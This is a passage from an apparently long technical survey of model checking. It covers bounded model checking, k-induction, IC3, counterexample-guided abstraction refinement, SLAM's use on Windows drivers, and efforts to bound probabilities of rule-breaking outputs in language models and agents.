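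The number of states grew quickly even in these small models. In Khan's model of one agent system, a complete check with two agents, one shared value and up to three operations covered 9,348,770 states in 38 seconds. With three agents and up to six operations, TLC passed 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing.

Khan also looked for stale generation in practice, using 100 GPT-4o sessions for each of six scenarios based on public templates. It occurred in 90 of the 100 sessions in the one scenario with a shared workspace, and in none of the other 500. It did not occur in any of 600 recorded runs from a public collection of multi-agent failures, though Khan could convert only about half of that collection. Whether agents conflict therefore depends largely on how developers connect them.

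A conflict over data does not always change what an agent does. Khan replaced the stale value with the up-to-date one and compared the agents' decisions. An agent that reviewed a shared document changed its decision in all 43 cases, while one that wrote definitions never did in 100 cases. A checker that treats every conflict as a dependency therefore explores more orders than necessary. But 100 trials are too few to justify skipping an order in a sound check, because the true rate of changed decisions could be as high as 3.6%.

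Dynamic partial-order reduction would suit agents in one respect: it requires a state graph without loops, which a tree of histories with a step limit provides, and it does not need states to recur. To reverse a conflict, however, the checker must return to an earlier state, so the scaffold would have to record the models' replies and replay them up to that point. After the reversal, the affected agents would see different results and need new replies. If one agent writes to a shared file and 13 others each read it once, there are 8,192 classes. At one minute per run, exploring them one after another would take almost six days. The search would still cover only one sampled reply in each situation, so it could miss violations that occur only with other replies.

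Developers can also design the environment so that order does not matter. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, using simulated agents moving around a grid. All agents choose their moves from the same snapshot, and the environment then determines which moves succeed. Under sequential settlement, it processes the moves one by one, while under four joint policies it considers them all together. If several agents choose the same cell, one joint policy rejects all their moves, and the other three pick a winner by fixed number, random ticket or rotating rank.

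Chen and colleagues set up eight situations with six agents and tried all 720 processing orders under each of the five policies, for a total of 28,800 trials. With tickets and ranks held fixed, every joint policy produced the same positions whatever the order. Sequential settlement produced up to six different outcomes. For example, when agents stand in a line and all want to move forward, an agent that is processed before the one ahead of it finds the next cell still occupied.

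A crude policy for making order irrelevant can keep agents from reaching their goals. In a task where six agents had to pass through a doorway, only 31.25% reached their goal in time when the environment rejected all conflicting moves, compared with 90.28% with random tickets and 89.58% with sequential settlement. Random tickets bring back some of the branching, because a model checker has to consider different draws. Fixed numbers avoid this and did about as well, with 91.67%, but they can favour the same agent every time.

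The agents in these tests followed a script. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 earlier runs with language models. The usable parts contained 5,379 proposed actions but only 150 moves, and no two agents validly competed for the same cell. All five policies would have produced identical positions, so these runs don't show how much order matters when language models compete.

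## Bounded model checking and its extension to full proofs

Bounded model checking looks for violations only within the first k steps of a run, whereas partial-order reduction skips runs that differ only in the order of independent steps. Biere, Cimatti, Clarke and Zhu introduced bounded model checking in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. Like the decision-diagram methods, it works with formulas, but each solution of its formula is a whole run rather than a single state.

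### All short runs in one formula

A run of k steps passes through k + 1 states, so the formula needs k + 1 copies of the state variables, v₀ to vₖ:

I(v₀) ∧ R(v₀, v₁) ∧ … ∧ R(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) ∧ [bad(v₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(vₖ)]

The formula states that the run starts in an initial state, each state follows from the previous one, and at least one state is bad. It is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes it true, exactly when the system can reach a bad state within k steps. This assumes that every state has a successor. Otherwise, a system could reach a bad state and halt before step k, and the formula would not cover that run.

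Somenzi and Bradley's paper *IC3*, named after an algorithm explained below, uses an example with three bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃. At each step, x₂ takes the old value of x₁, x₃ takes the old value of x₂, and x₁ takes either value. All bits start at 0, and the bad state is 111. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the values x₁ takes in the first three steps.

| Step | x₁ x₂ x₃ | Bad if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 | never |
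| 1 | a₁ 0 0 | never |
| 2 | a₂ a₁ 0 | never |
| 3 | a₃ a₂ a₁ | a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 1 |

The formula has no solution for k = 0, 1 or 2. For k = 3 it has exactly one, the run 000, 100, 110, 111. A checker that tries the bounds in increasing order always finds a shortest counterexample first, and short counterexamples are easier to understand.

### Why satisfiability solvers made this practical

A satisfiability solver is a program that decides whether a Boolean formula has a solution. The problem is NP-complete, but solvers are fast on many formulas that come from real circuits. A typical solver works as follows:

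1. Choose a variable and give it a value.
2. Derive the values that now follow. In the example, setting x₁ to 1 at step 1 forces x₂ to be 1 at step 2 and x₃ to be 1 at step 3.
3. If this leads to a contradiction, find a set of choices that caused it. Add a clause, which is an "or" of variables and negated variables, that rules out this combination, and undo the latest choices.
4. Continue until every variable has a value. If a contradiction follows without any choices, the formula has no solution.

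A clause added in step 3 applies to the rest of the search, so one contradiction can rule out a huge number of other assignments.

A bounded check needs only one solution of its formula, so it doesn't have to build a decision diagram representing all of them. The formula grows linearly with k, and the method doesn't require finding a good variable order. Biere reported that a solver found a violation of length 37 in 69 seconds in a circuit with 9,510 latches, which are one-bit memory cells. The circuit has 2⁹⁵¹⁰ combinations of latch values, or about 6 × 10²⁸⁶², but the formula needs only 38 copies of the 9,510 bits, or 361,380 variables, plus those for inputs and gates.

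If the formula has no solution, no run breaks the rule within k steps, but one may break it at step k + 1. With 1,000 bits instead of three, the register above passes every check up to k = 999 and fails at k = 1,000. A bounded check examines an under-approximation, a model that contains only some of the real system's behaviours. It is good at finding errors, but Bradley's *Understanding IC3* calls it "practically incomplete" as a method of proof.

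### How large the bound has to be

For a finite system, some bound is always large enough for a full proof. Let d be the system's diameter measured from its initial states, which is the smallest number such that the system can reach each of its reachable states in at most d steps. If a check with k = d finds no violation, it has covered every reachable state and therefore proves the rule.

The diameter can be much smaller than the number of states. In the lock with n processes, the states farthest from the start have one process critical and all the others waiting. Reaching one takes n + 1 steps, because all n processes must start waiting and one must enter. With 30 processes, a check that finds no violation for k = 31 therefore covers all 17 billion reachable states.

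Finding d is difficult for a system that nobody has analysed by hand. Confirming that d is large enough requires showing that for every state reachable in d + 1 steps, there exists a run of at most d steps that also reaches it. An ordinary satisfiability solver handles "there exists" but not "for every … there exists", and formulas that combine the two are much harder to solve.

Checkers can instead use the length of the longest run that never repeats a state. *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2026), a set of lecture slides from TU Graz, explains how to find it. The checker takes the formula for a run of k steps, requires all the states to be different, and increases k until the formula has no solution. This bound is safe because a shortest run to a state never visits the same state twice, but it can be far larger than the diameter. The two-process lock has a diameter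 of 3, while its longest run without repetition has 6 steps. If 30 bits can take any values at every step, the diameter is 1 and the longest run without repetition has 2³⁰ − 1 steps, or about a billion.

Sometimes even the diameter is too large. In an example from the slides, a counter i starts at 0, goes up by 1 each round and returns to 0 after reaching n. The rule to check is that i never exceeds n. The diameter is n, so for n = 1,000,000 the formula would need a million copies of the transition relation. But a person can easily see that the rule holds. If i is at most n now, it is at most n after the next round, because it either returns to 0 or was below n before going up by 1.

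### Induction over several steps

That argument is a proof by induction. It shows that the initial states are good and that a good state never leads directly to a bad one. But many true rules fail the second part because some unreachable good state leads to a bad one.

Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described stronger forms of induction for this purpose. In k-induction, a solver checks two things:

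- **Base case.** No run from an initial state reaches a bad state in fewer than k steps. This is an ordinary bounded check.
- **Induction step.** No sequence of k good states, starting anywhere, leads directly to a bad state. The corresponding formula, which must have no solution, is good(v₀) ∧ R(v₀, v₁) ∧ good(v₁) ∧ … ∧ R(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) ∧ bad(vₖ).

A larger k makes the induction step easier to satisfy, because an unreachable state can make the step fail only if enough good states can come before it. Another small system from Somenzi and Bradley, with two bits x₁ and x₂, illustrates this.

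| State x₁x₂ | Role | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | initial | 00 |
| 01 | unreachable | 01, 11 |
| 11 | unreachable | 10 |
| 10 | bad, unreachable | 10 |

The system stays in 00 forever, so the rule holds. With k = 1, the induction step fails because the good state 11 leads to 10. With k = 2, it fails because of the sequence 01, 11, 10. With k = 3, it fails because of 01, 01, 11, 10, and it fails for every larger k because 01 can repeat more times. Requiring all states in the sequence to be different fixes this. The longest sequence that still leads to 10 is then 01, 11, 10, so the proof succeeds with k = 3.

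With this requirement, k-induction eventually proves every true safety property of a finite system, although the necessary k can again be enormous. For infinite systems, it may never succeed. In a program from *Understanding IC3*, x and y both start at 1, and each round adds the old x to y and 1 to x. The property to prove is that y is always at least 1. For any k, the induction step fails if it starts at x = −k and y = k(k + 1)/2, because k good states then lead to a bad one. With k = 3, for example, y takes the values 6, 3, 1 and 0. The proof is easy with the lemma that x is never negative. This lemma is inductive, and so is the property once the lemma is assumed.

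### Finding the missing lemma

Ken McMillan's 2003 interpolation method obtains such lemmas from failed searches for a counterexample. TU Graz's *Property-Directed Reachability or IC3* (2024) gives pseudocode for it. The checker keeps a set of states Q, which starts as the set of initial states. It splits the bounded formula into A, the first step from Q, and B, the remaining steps to a bad state. If A and B have no solution together, the solver's proof yields an interpolant, a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and mentions only the state after the first step. The interpolant describes a set that contains every successor of Q but no state from which the remaining steps can reach a bad state. The checker adds this set to Q and repeats. If nothing new enters Q, then Q contains every reachable state and the rule holds. If the checker finds a solution after Q has grown, it starts again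 with a larger k, because an interpolant may include unreachable states and the solution may not be a real run.

Bradley (2011), in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, introduced IC3, which avoids long formulas altogether. Every solver call involves a single copy of the transition relation. IC3 maintains a list of sets of states called frames, F₀ to Fₖ. F₀ contains the initial states, and each later Fᵢ contains at least all states that the system can reach in i steps or fewer. Four conditions always hold:

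- The initial states belong to F₀.
- Each frame contains the one before it.
- No frame contains a bad state.
- Every successor of a state in Fᵢ belongs to Fᵢ₊₁, for i below k.

Each frame after F₀ consists of the good states that satisfy a list of clauses. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Check that no violation occurs within one step. Set k = 1 and let F₁ be all good states.
2. Look for a state s in Fₖ that leads directly to a bad state. If there is one, go to step 4.
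3. If there is none, add a new frame Fₖ₊₁ containing all good states. Copy each clause from a frame to the next one if it still holds after every step from the earlier frame. If two neighbouring frames are now equal, the rule holds. Otherwise, increase k by 1 and return to step 2.
4. Find the last frame Fᵢ in which no state other than s leads to s. If even an initial state leads to s, the rule fails.
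5. Write the clause that excludes only s, and drop as many parts of it as possible. The shorter clause must still hold in the initial states and must still hold after any step from a state in Fᵢ that satisfies it. Add it to all frames up to Fᵢ₊₁.
6. If s is still in Fₖ, some predecessor t in Fᵢ₊₁ is responsible. Treat t in the same way first, one frame earlier, and then return to s. When s is gone, return to step 2.

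Step 5 lets IC3 avoid removing states one by one. In a system with 100 bits, the clause that excludes only s has 100 parts. If IC3 can reduce it to three, the clause excludes 2⁹⁷ states, an eighth of all combinations.

For the two-bit system, F₀ is {00} and F₁ starts as {00, 01, 11}. State 11 leads to the bad state 10, and no state in F₀ leads to 11. The clause that excludes only 11 is ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂. IC3 can shorten it to ¬x₂, which holds in 00 and after every step from 00. Adding ¬x₂ to F₁ leaves only 00, which does not lead to the bad state. IC3 then creates F₂ and copies ¬x₂ into it, which makes F₁ and F₂ equal and completes the proof.

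IC3 might have shortened the clause to ¬x₁ instead. F₁ would then be {00, 01}, and 11 would reappear in F₂, because 01 leads to it. IC3 would examine 01, find that no other state leads there, and derive ¬x₂ after all. An unlucky choice adds work but does not make the result wrong. The final frame also serves as a certificate, because anyone can check that it contains the initial states, contains no bad state and has no transition leading out of it.

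Bradley reports that on a nontrivial problem, IC3 typically makes tens of thousands of very easy solver calls and produces hundreds or thousands of intermediate lemmas. IC3 came third in the 2010 hardware model checking competition despite using an outdated solver. Bounded checking often finds errors faster, but *Understanding IC3* reports that industrial users have found deep errors with IC3 that other formal techniques missed.

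### Bounded checking of current software

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three established checkers on C programs from the 2026 software verification competition, SV-COMP. The comparison used 27 tasks from an Amazon library and 29 Linux driver tasks, all of which contain a reachable error.

| Checker | Method | Safe library tasks proved (of 20) | False alarms | Library errors found (of 7) | Driver errors found (of 29) |
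|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | bounded checking | 18 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| ESBMC | k-induction | 13 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| CPAchecker | abstraction | 5 | 1 | 4 | 13 |

Plain bounded checking did best on the library, even at confirming that programs were safe. For software, a checker unrolls each loop a limited number of times. If it also shows that no loop can run longer, the result is a full proof, so programs with short loops do not need induction. The drivers are larger, and CBMC left 19 of them undecided. ESBMC also declared one faulty driver safe. These results come from a small sample and are not the competition's official ranking, but they show that a method capable of full proofs does not necessarily prove more programs safe in practice.

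Sun and colleagues ran this comparison to evaluate BMC-Agent, in which language model agents propose specifications and a bounded checker tests code against them. For each function, an agent writes a contract stating what callers must supply and what they get back. In one example, a function reads four bytes from an address, and the agent's first contract requires only that the address is not null. The checker finds a run that reads past the end of a shorter buffer, so the agent adds the requirement that four bytes are readable, and a solver checks that the known callers meet it. The checker can then use the contract in place of the function's code, which keeps the formulas small. With BMC-Agent, CBMC found 18 of the 29 driver errors instead of 10. Some reports are wrong, and manual review confirmed 21 of 43 in an operating system written largely by AI. The estimated cost for that system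 was about 15 cents per function. By 23 November 2026, the Linux maintainers had merged 14 of 42 proposed fixes, and Sun and colleagues had confirmed 68 defects in eleven other projects. When BMC-Agent reports a function as clean, the result holds only within the bound and under a contract that an agent wrote.

### Trees of likely tokens

Bounded checking can also be applied to what a language model writes. Text generation has an obvious bound, the maximum number of tokens, but the tree of possible texts is far too wide to build in full. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the likely branches. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, builds a Markov chain:

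1. Run the model on the current text to get the probability of every possible next token.
2. Keep the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α, but never more than a fixed number of them.
3. Add a state for each extended text, and send the remaining probability to a terminal state.
4. Repeat for every extended text until the maximum length.

A scoring program assigns each text a number that measures, for example, its sentiment or its similarity to a protected work. Storm then computes the probability of reaching a text with a certain score. The PCTL in the title is a temporal logic for stating rules about such probabilities.

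The approach depends on a few tokens having most of the probability. On 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens together had more than 90% of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models, while Llama 2 spread its probability more widely. The next table gives the number of states and the total time for the male-leaning check, using the opening "The player won because", five new tokens, α = 0.8 and at most 15 tokens per step.

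| Model | States | Time | Text leans male | Text leans female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.20% | 0.01% |
| Genstruct 7B | 28,528 | 55 minutes | 2.24% | 0.11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 188,108 | 9.2 hours | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 255,085 | 13.3 hours | 3.65% | 0.30% |

These models are old and small, but the growth comes from the tree itself. Runs with five new tokens took up to 13 hours. For the longest texts tested, which had ten new tokens, Gross and colleagues lowered α to 0.6 and kept at most three tokens per step.

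The probabilities are exact for the reduced tree but not for the model. If each step keeps at least 80% of the probability, five steps keep at least 0.8⁵, or 33%. Up to 67% may be missing, and more if a step reaches its limit of 15 tokens before reaching 80%. For Mistral, the true probability of male-leaning text could be between 3.65% and about 71%. With α = 0.6 and ten steps, the guaranteed share is 0.6%. Gross and colleagues do not report how much probability went to the terminal states, so we cannot conclude from the table that these models lean male overall.

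A reduced tree can still prove that something is common, because the omitted branches can only add to its probability. Given the opening words of Nabokov's *Lolita*, Gemma 7B continued with a near copy of the original with a probability of at least 33%, compared with at least 6% for Gemma 2B. A safety check, however, usually needs an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

Gross and colleagues also replaced "player" with synonyms. "Athlete" and "champ" led to male-leaning text much more often than "contestant" and "jock" did. This is direct evidence against treating prompts that differ only in wording as one state.

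### Carrying the missing probability as an error bound

*BEAVER* accounts for the omitted probability in its result. It sorts the texts found so far into complete responses that satisfy the rule, complete responses that violate it, and unresolved texts. If these groups have total probabilities of 55%, 15% and 30%, the probability that a response satisfies the rule is between 55% and 85%, however the unresolved texts continue.

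At each step, BEAVER takes the unresolved text with the highest probability. If the text is complete, BEAVER uses a fixed test to check whether it violates the rule. Otherwise, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its extensions, which become new unresolved texts. To save memory, BEAVER discards unlikely branches but still counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds stay sound. It stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a tolerance ε, or when it reaches its limit on model runs.

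With this order, BEAVER reaches a given tolerance in as few model runs as any method that starts from the empty response and expands one text per run. A text is never more likely than its own beginning, so any such method has to expand every incomplete text with a probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only those.

The experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and responses of up to 32 tokens. As in the earlier email test, the threshold for a risky prompt was a 10% chance of a violation. The table gives the results for 300 adversarial prompts meant to elicit toxic text.

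| Model | Average bounds on non-toxic probability | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.4% to 90.8% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56.6% to 78.6% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.4% to 39.4% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% to 31.7% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2% to 23.7% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The bounds clearly separated the two Qwen3 models from the others. But even at 32 tokens, an average of 21 to 39 percentage points of probability remained unresolved. On a test for insecure code, 40% to 54% of the prompts remained undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

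With the same budget, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts in the toxicity test as a baseline that samples responses and adds up their exact probabilities. Drawing the same response twice adds nothing to the baseline's total. This method differs from the usual statistical estimate from samples, whose bounds narrow much faster but hold only with a stated confidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, an earlier approach, gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

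Length is the main obstacle to using BEAVER on agents. If the most likely token always has a probability of 95%, then after 135 tokens even the most likely text has a probability below 0.1%, the tolerance used for the 32-token responses. The median agent step in Zhu and colleagues' data had 214 tokens. BEAVER would not complete a single response of that length, and its bounds would stay at 0% and 100% unless violations showed up early. If the most likely token always had a probability of 99%, the most likely 214-token step would have a probability of 12%, but 40 such steps in a row would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻³⁸.

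One way around this is to sample the long part of an output and bound only the short part that follows. BEAVER did this with two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. It sampled the reasoning and bounded the probability of a rule-breaking answer. In the code test, the reasoning sometimes contained a draft that passed the security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure. One could likewise sample an agent's run up to a critical moment and bound the probability that its next command is forbidden. The bound would be exact for that moment, but the moments themselves would still be sampled.

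### Why a bound does not extend to longer agent runs

A bounded check of a circuit can be extended to a full proof because the circuit's diameter is finite or an induction step succeeds, but neither condition holds for an open-ended agent.

The context records the whole history, so no run ever repeats a state. Without a step limit, states can therefore be arbitrarily far from the start, and there is no diameter. If the scaffold enforces a limit of T steps, T is a sufficient bound, and nobody has to compute it. But checking up to T means searching the entire tree of histories, which is far too large for runs of typical length.

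The induction step fails for a different reason. For the booking agent, it would have to show that k steps without an unconfirmed booking are never followed by an unconfirmed booking. But the model can write the booking command after almost any context, however many good steps came before, so a larger k does not help. IC3 would not find a lemma to exclude these contexts either, because the agent can actually reach them, and IC3's lemmas exclude only unreachable states.

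A weaker claim would be probabilistic, that if violations are rare in each of the first k steps, they are also rare in step k + 1. Proving it would require showing how the model responds to all longer contexts, and existing proofs about transformers cover only small changes to short inputs. Behaviour may also change later in a run. For example, an agent may follow a rule for 40 steps, and then compaction may remove the rule from its context before step 41.

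Induction does work for rules that the scaffold enforces. If the scaffold records which flight the user has confirmed and blocks any other booking, no permitted step leads to a violation. The proof succeeds with k = 1 whatever the model writes, and its length does not depend on how long the agent runs. A bounded search can also cover every path through a tool workflow if a developer has fixed the steps in advance and the workflow has no unbounded loops.

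## Abstraction and its refinement by counterexamples

Unlike symmetry reduction, which merges only states that behave alike, abstraction can also merge states that behave differently, as long as the smaller model still allows everything the real system can do. This can shrink the model far more, but the smaller model may contain violations that the real system does not have. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) described an automatic way to recognize these false violations and use them to refine the model.

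### What an abstraction has to preserve

An abstraction mapping h assigns each state s of the real system to an abstract state h(s). An abstract state therefore stands for a set of real states. The mapping and the abstract system have to meet three conditions:

- If s is an initial state, h(s) is an initial abstract state.
- If the real system can move from s to t, the abstract system can move from h(s) to h(t).
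- No abstract state contains both good and bad real states. An abstract state counts as bad if its real states are bad.

If the abstract system never reaches a bad state, neither does the real one. Suppose the real system has a run from an initial state to a bad state. Replacing each state s on this run with h(s) gives a sequence that starts in an initial abstract state, takes only steps the abstract system allows, and ends in a bad abstract state. So the abstract system reaches a bad state too.

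The same argument covers every rule about all runs, including liveness properties. It fails for rules that require some run to exist, because that run may exist only in the abstract system.

A rule can hold in the real system and still fail in the abstract one. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The real light obeys the rule that it always turns red again. If green and yellow are merged into one abstract state, "go", the abstract system can stay in "go" forever, because the real light can move from green to yellow. The abstract run red, go, go, go, … breaks the rule, but no real run corresponds to it, so it is called a spurious counterexample. A violation in the abstract system therefore has to be checked against the real one, although a verdict of "safe" can be trusted.

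### The refinement loop

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement does this checking automatically. For a safety property, it works as follows:

1. Choose a coarse abstraction mapping and build the abstract system. It gets a transition from a to b if at least one real state in a has a successor in b.
2. Check the abstract system. If the rule holds there, it holds in the real system, and the loop ends.
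3. Otherwise, take the abstract counterexample a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and replay it on the real system. Let S₁ be the set of real initial states in a₁. Compute each later set Sᵢ by taking the successors of Sᵢ₋₁ and keeping those that belong to aᵢ.
4. If Sₙ contains a state, the violation is real. Report it and stop.
5. Otherwise, find the last set Sᵢ that is not empty. Split aᵢ so that the states in Sᵢ are separate from the states in aᵢ that have a successor in aᵢ₊₁. Return to step 2.

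Step 5 works because the abstract transition from aᵢ to aᵢ₊₁ must come from some real state in aᵢ that the replay did not reach. The counterexample exists only because the mapping grouped that state with states the replay did reach.

The three-bit lock from the section on symbolic model checking shows the whole loop. Bits c₁ and c₂ record whether each process is critical, and t records whether the lock is taken. Suppose the first mapping ignores t and keeps only the number of critical processes.

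| Abstract state | Real states (c₁c₂t) |
|---|---|
| none critical | 000, 001 |
| one critical | 100, 101, 010, 011 |
| two critical (bad) | 110, 111 |

The abstract system can move from "none" to "one", because the real system can move from 000 to 101. It can also move from "one" to "two", because in state 010 process 2 is critical while the lock is free, so process 1 can enter. The checker reports the counterexample "none", "one", "two".

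The replay starts with S₁ = {000}. Either process can enter, so S₂ = {101, 011}. In both states the lock is taken and the only possible move is to leave, so S₃ is empty. The abstract transition comes from states 100 and 010, in which one process is critical and the lock is free. The checker therefore splits "one critical" into "one critical, lock taken" and "one critical, lock free".

In the second round, "none critical" leads only to "one critical, lock taken", which leads only back to "none critical". The system never reaches the bad state, so the rule holds. If the bad state becomes "two or more critical", the same four abstract states are also enough to prove the rule for the full lock with 30 processes.

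### Where to split

The counterexample does not fully determine the split. In another example by Clarke and colleagues, a variable takes values from 1 to 12, and each abstract state contains three consecutive values. The replay gets stuck in the abstract state {7, 8, 9} because it reaches only 9, which has no successor in the next abstract state. The value 7 has such a successor, but the replay does not reach it, so the split must separate 7 from 9. The value 8 can go with either, because the replay does not reach it and it has no successor in the next abstract state.

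The best split creates as few new abstract states as possible. With several variables, the mapping has to group the values of variables rather than individual states, and finding the coarsest split is NP-hard. If there are no neutral states like 8, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Clarke and colleagues therefore treat the neutral states as if they were responsible for the transition. The resulting split may be finer than necessary, but it always removes the spurious counterexample.

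A counterexample to a liveness property ends in a loop, so the replay has to go around it repeatedly. Clarke and colleagues show that a limited number of rounds is enough. If an abstract state on the loop contains m real states and the replay completes m + 1 rounds, it must have visited one of those states twice, which closes a real loop. For the traffic light, "go" contains two real states. The replay passes through green and yellow and then fails, because the next state is red.

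Refinement always ends on a finite system, because each split makes at least one abstract state smaller. In the worst case, it ends only when every abstract state contains a single real state. The abstract system is then identical to the real one, with no reduction in size.

The method saves much more time on some designs than on others. Clarke and colleagues compared it with a checker that already removed variables with no influence on the rule. On the largest of five public designs, a model of a PCI bus, the time fell from 2,343 to 546 seconds. On another, it fell only from 35 to 30 seconds. The strongest result was on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers. Two other model checkers failed on it, while the new method found a previously unknown error after three refinements. Fujitsu engineers had first simplified the design by hand, from about 61,500 lines of code to 10,600.

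### Predicate abstraction

Clarke and colleagues derive the first mapping from the conditions in the program. Suppose x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the program tests only whether x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine pairs of values then fall into five classes. For example, (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong together because each test gives the same result for both.

*Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997) had applied a similar idea to systems with infinitely many states. In predicate abstraction, the user chooses a list of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the program's variables. An abstract state records which predicates are true, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ abstract states, even if the variables can hold any integer.

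An infinite system has too many states to list its transitions one by one, so Graf and Saidi used the theorem prover PVS to compute the abstract transitions. For each action and each predicate, the prover tries to show that the predicate must be true after the action, and then that it must be false. If neither proof succeeds, the abstract system allows both. For example, if an action adds 1 to an integer x and the predicate x > 0 is true beforehand, it is also true afterwards. If the predicate is false beforehand, x could be 0, which becomes 1, or −5, which becomes −4, so the abstract system allows both results.

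A weak prover makes the abstraction less precise but not unsound. When it misses a valid proof, the abstract system gets an extra transition and remains an over-approximation.

Graf and Saidi tested this method on a protocol from Philips that sends packets of any length and gives up after a fixed but arbitrary number of attempts. They used 19 predicates taken from the protocol's conditions, and the search reached 475 of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible combinations. Building the graph took five hours on a workstation of the time, because each successor needs several proofs. Earlier proofs of the same protocol had required people to supply complicated lemmas.

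### SLAM and Windows drivers

Microsoft's SLAM project combined predicate abstraction with automatic refinement for C programs. It was used mainly on device drivers, the programs that connect hardware to the operating system. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) attributes 85% of system crashes in Windows XP to driver errors. These errors often come from the complicated rules for calling Windows functions. For example, a driver must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation.

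SLAM first adds a variable to the driver that records whether the lock is taken, along with an error state for acquiring it twice or releasing it when it is free. It then translates the driver into a Boolean program, which has the same branches, loops and procedure calls but only Boolean variables, one for each predicate. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011) illustrates the process with code of roughly this form:

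1. If x > 0, acquire the lock.
2. Copy some data, without changing x.
3. If x > 0, release the lock.

At first, the only predicate is "the lock is taken". The Boolean program does not track x, so it can take either branch at each test. The checker finds a run that skips the first branch and takes the second, which releases a free lock.

To replay this run, SLAM collects the conditions under which the C program would follow it, here ¬(x > 0) ∧ (x > 0). No value of x satisfies this formula, so the counterexample is spurious. SLAM adds the predicate x > 0 and builds a new Boolean program, in which both tests always have the same result. The error state is now unreachable, which proves the rule for every value of x and any data the program copies.

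On longer runs, most conditions have nothing to do with the contradiction, and SLAM tries to leave them out. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010), which describes an improved version, gives the example of a program that sets x to y, adds 1 to x, tests whether a > 0, and fails if x = y + 2. The tool works backwards from the failure. Before the two assignments, the condition x = y + 2 becomes y + 1 = y + 2, which is impossible whatever the value of a. The tool therefore adds the predicate x = y + 2 and none about a.

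The abstraction can have far fewer states than the driver. In a rough calculation from the 2006 paper, a driver with 100,000 lines needs about 200,000 abstract states for the lock rule, two for each line. A small abstraction is enough because most of the Windows rules depend on the order in which a driver calls functions, and little on its data.

### Results on real drivers

The tool built on SLAM, Static Driver Verifier, needed no input from driver developers beyond their code. But somebody had to write the rules and a model of Windows, because a driver's behavior depends on the system that calls it. The model replaces each Windows function with a short substitute. One returns either "success" or "insufficient resources", and the checker explores both, so it reaches error-handling code that tests rarely run.

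In 2006, Ball and colleagues reported results for 126 drivers and more than 60 rules. Developers confirmed 75% to 80% of the reported errors that the team investigated with them. All the false reports came from inaccuracies in the rules or in the model of Windows. Refinement cannot remove these false reports, because it compares the abstraction with the C code it is given, not with Windows.

A later version, SLAM2, reduced the share of checks that gave a false alarm or no useful result from 25.7% to under 4% for drivers that use the older Windows interface, WDM. For drivers that use a newer interface, the share was under 0.05%. These figures come from 5,727 checks on 69 drivers. During the development of Windows 7, the tool found 270 real errors in 140 drivers after Microsoft had already run all its other tools on them.

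SLAM was fast enough for routine use. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes a test of 100 drivers against 80 rules that took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine. Over 97% of the 8,000 checks produced a proof or an error within the 20-minute limit. The largest driver had about 30,000 lines. SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, multithreaded programs, or rules that depend on the shape of linked data structures.

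Writing the rules was a bottleneck at first, and one senior manager said it took a PhD. After the team wrote guidelines in 2007, engineers and interns without training in formal verification wrote or revised 150 of the more than 210 rules in the version for Windows 7. This is encouraging for writing precise rules in a new field, but these rule writers had one well-documented interface and could test each rule on many existing drivers.

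SLAM also shows that a tool based on a sound method can still be unsound. Ball and colleagues found that the first version sometimes removed too many abstract transitions and so declared faulty drivers correct. When they compared SLAM2 with another checker, Yogi, on the older type of driver, SLAM2 found 18 real errors that Yogi missed, and Yogi found two that SLAM2 missed.

Microsoft has since retired Static Driver Verifier in favour of CodeQL, which lets developers query code as if it were a database. The driver team explains in Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* that CodeQL works on more kinds of driver projects and makes new checks easier to write, but does not yet offer all of Static Driver Verifier's checks.

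### When refinement does not end

If a program has unlimited integers or memory, each refinement can remove one spurious counterexample and leave infinitely many others. For example, a program might set x and y to 0, add 1 to both any number of times, and then subtract 1 from both until x is 0. The property to check is that y is also 0 at the end.

Suppose the checker starts with the predicates x = 0 and y = 0. After one addition, both are false. After one subtraction, the abstract system allows x to be 0 while y is not, which is a violation. The replay shows that both variables were 1, so the checker adds the predicates x = 1 and y = 1. This removes the counterexample with one addition but not the one with two. To remove that one, the checker adds x = 2 and y = 2, and the process continues forever.

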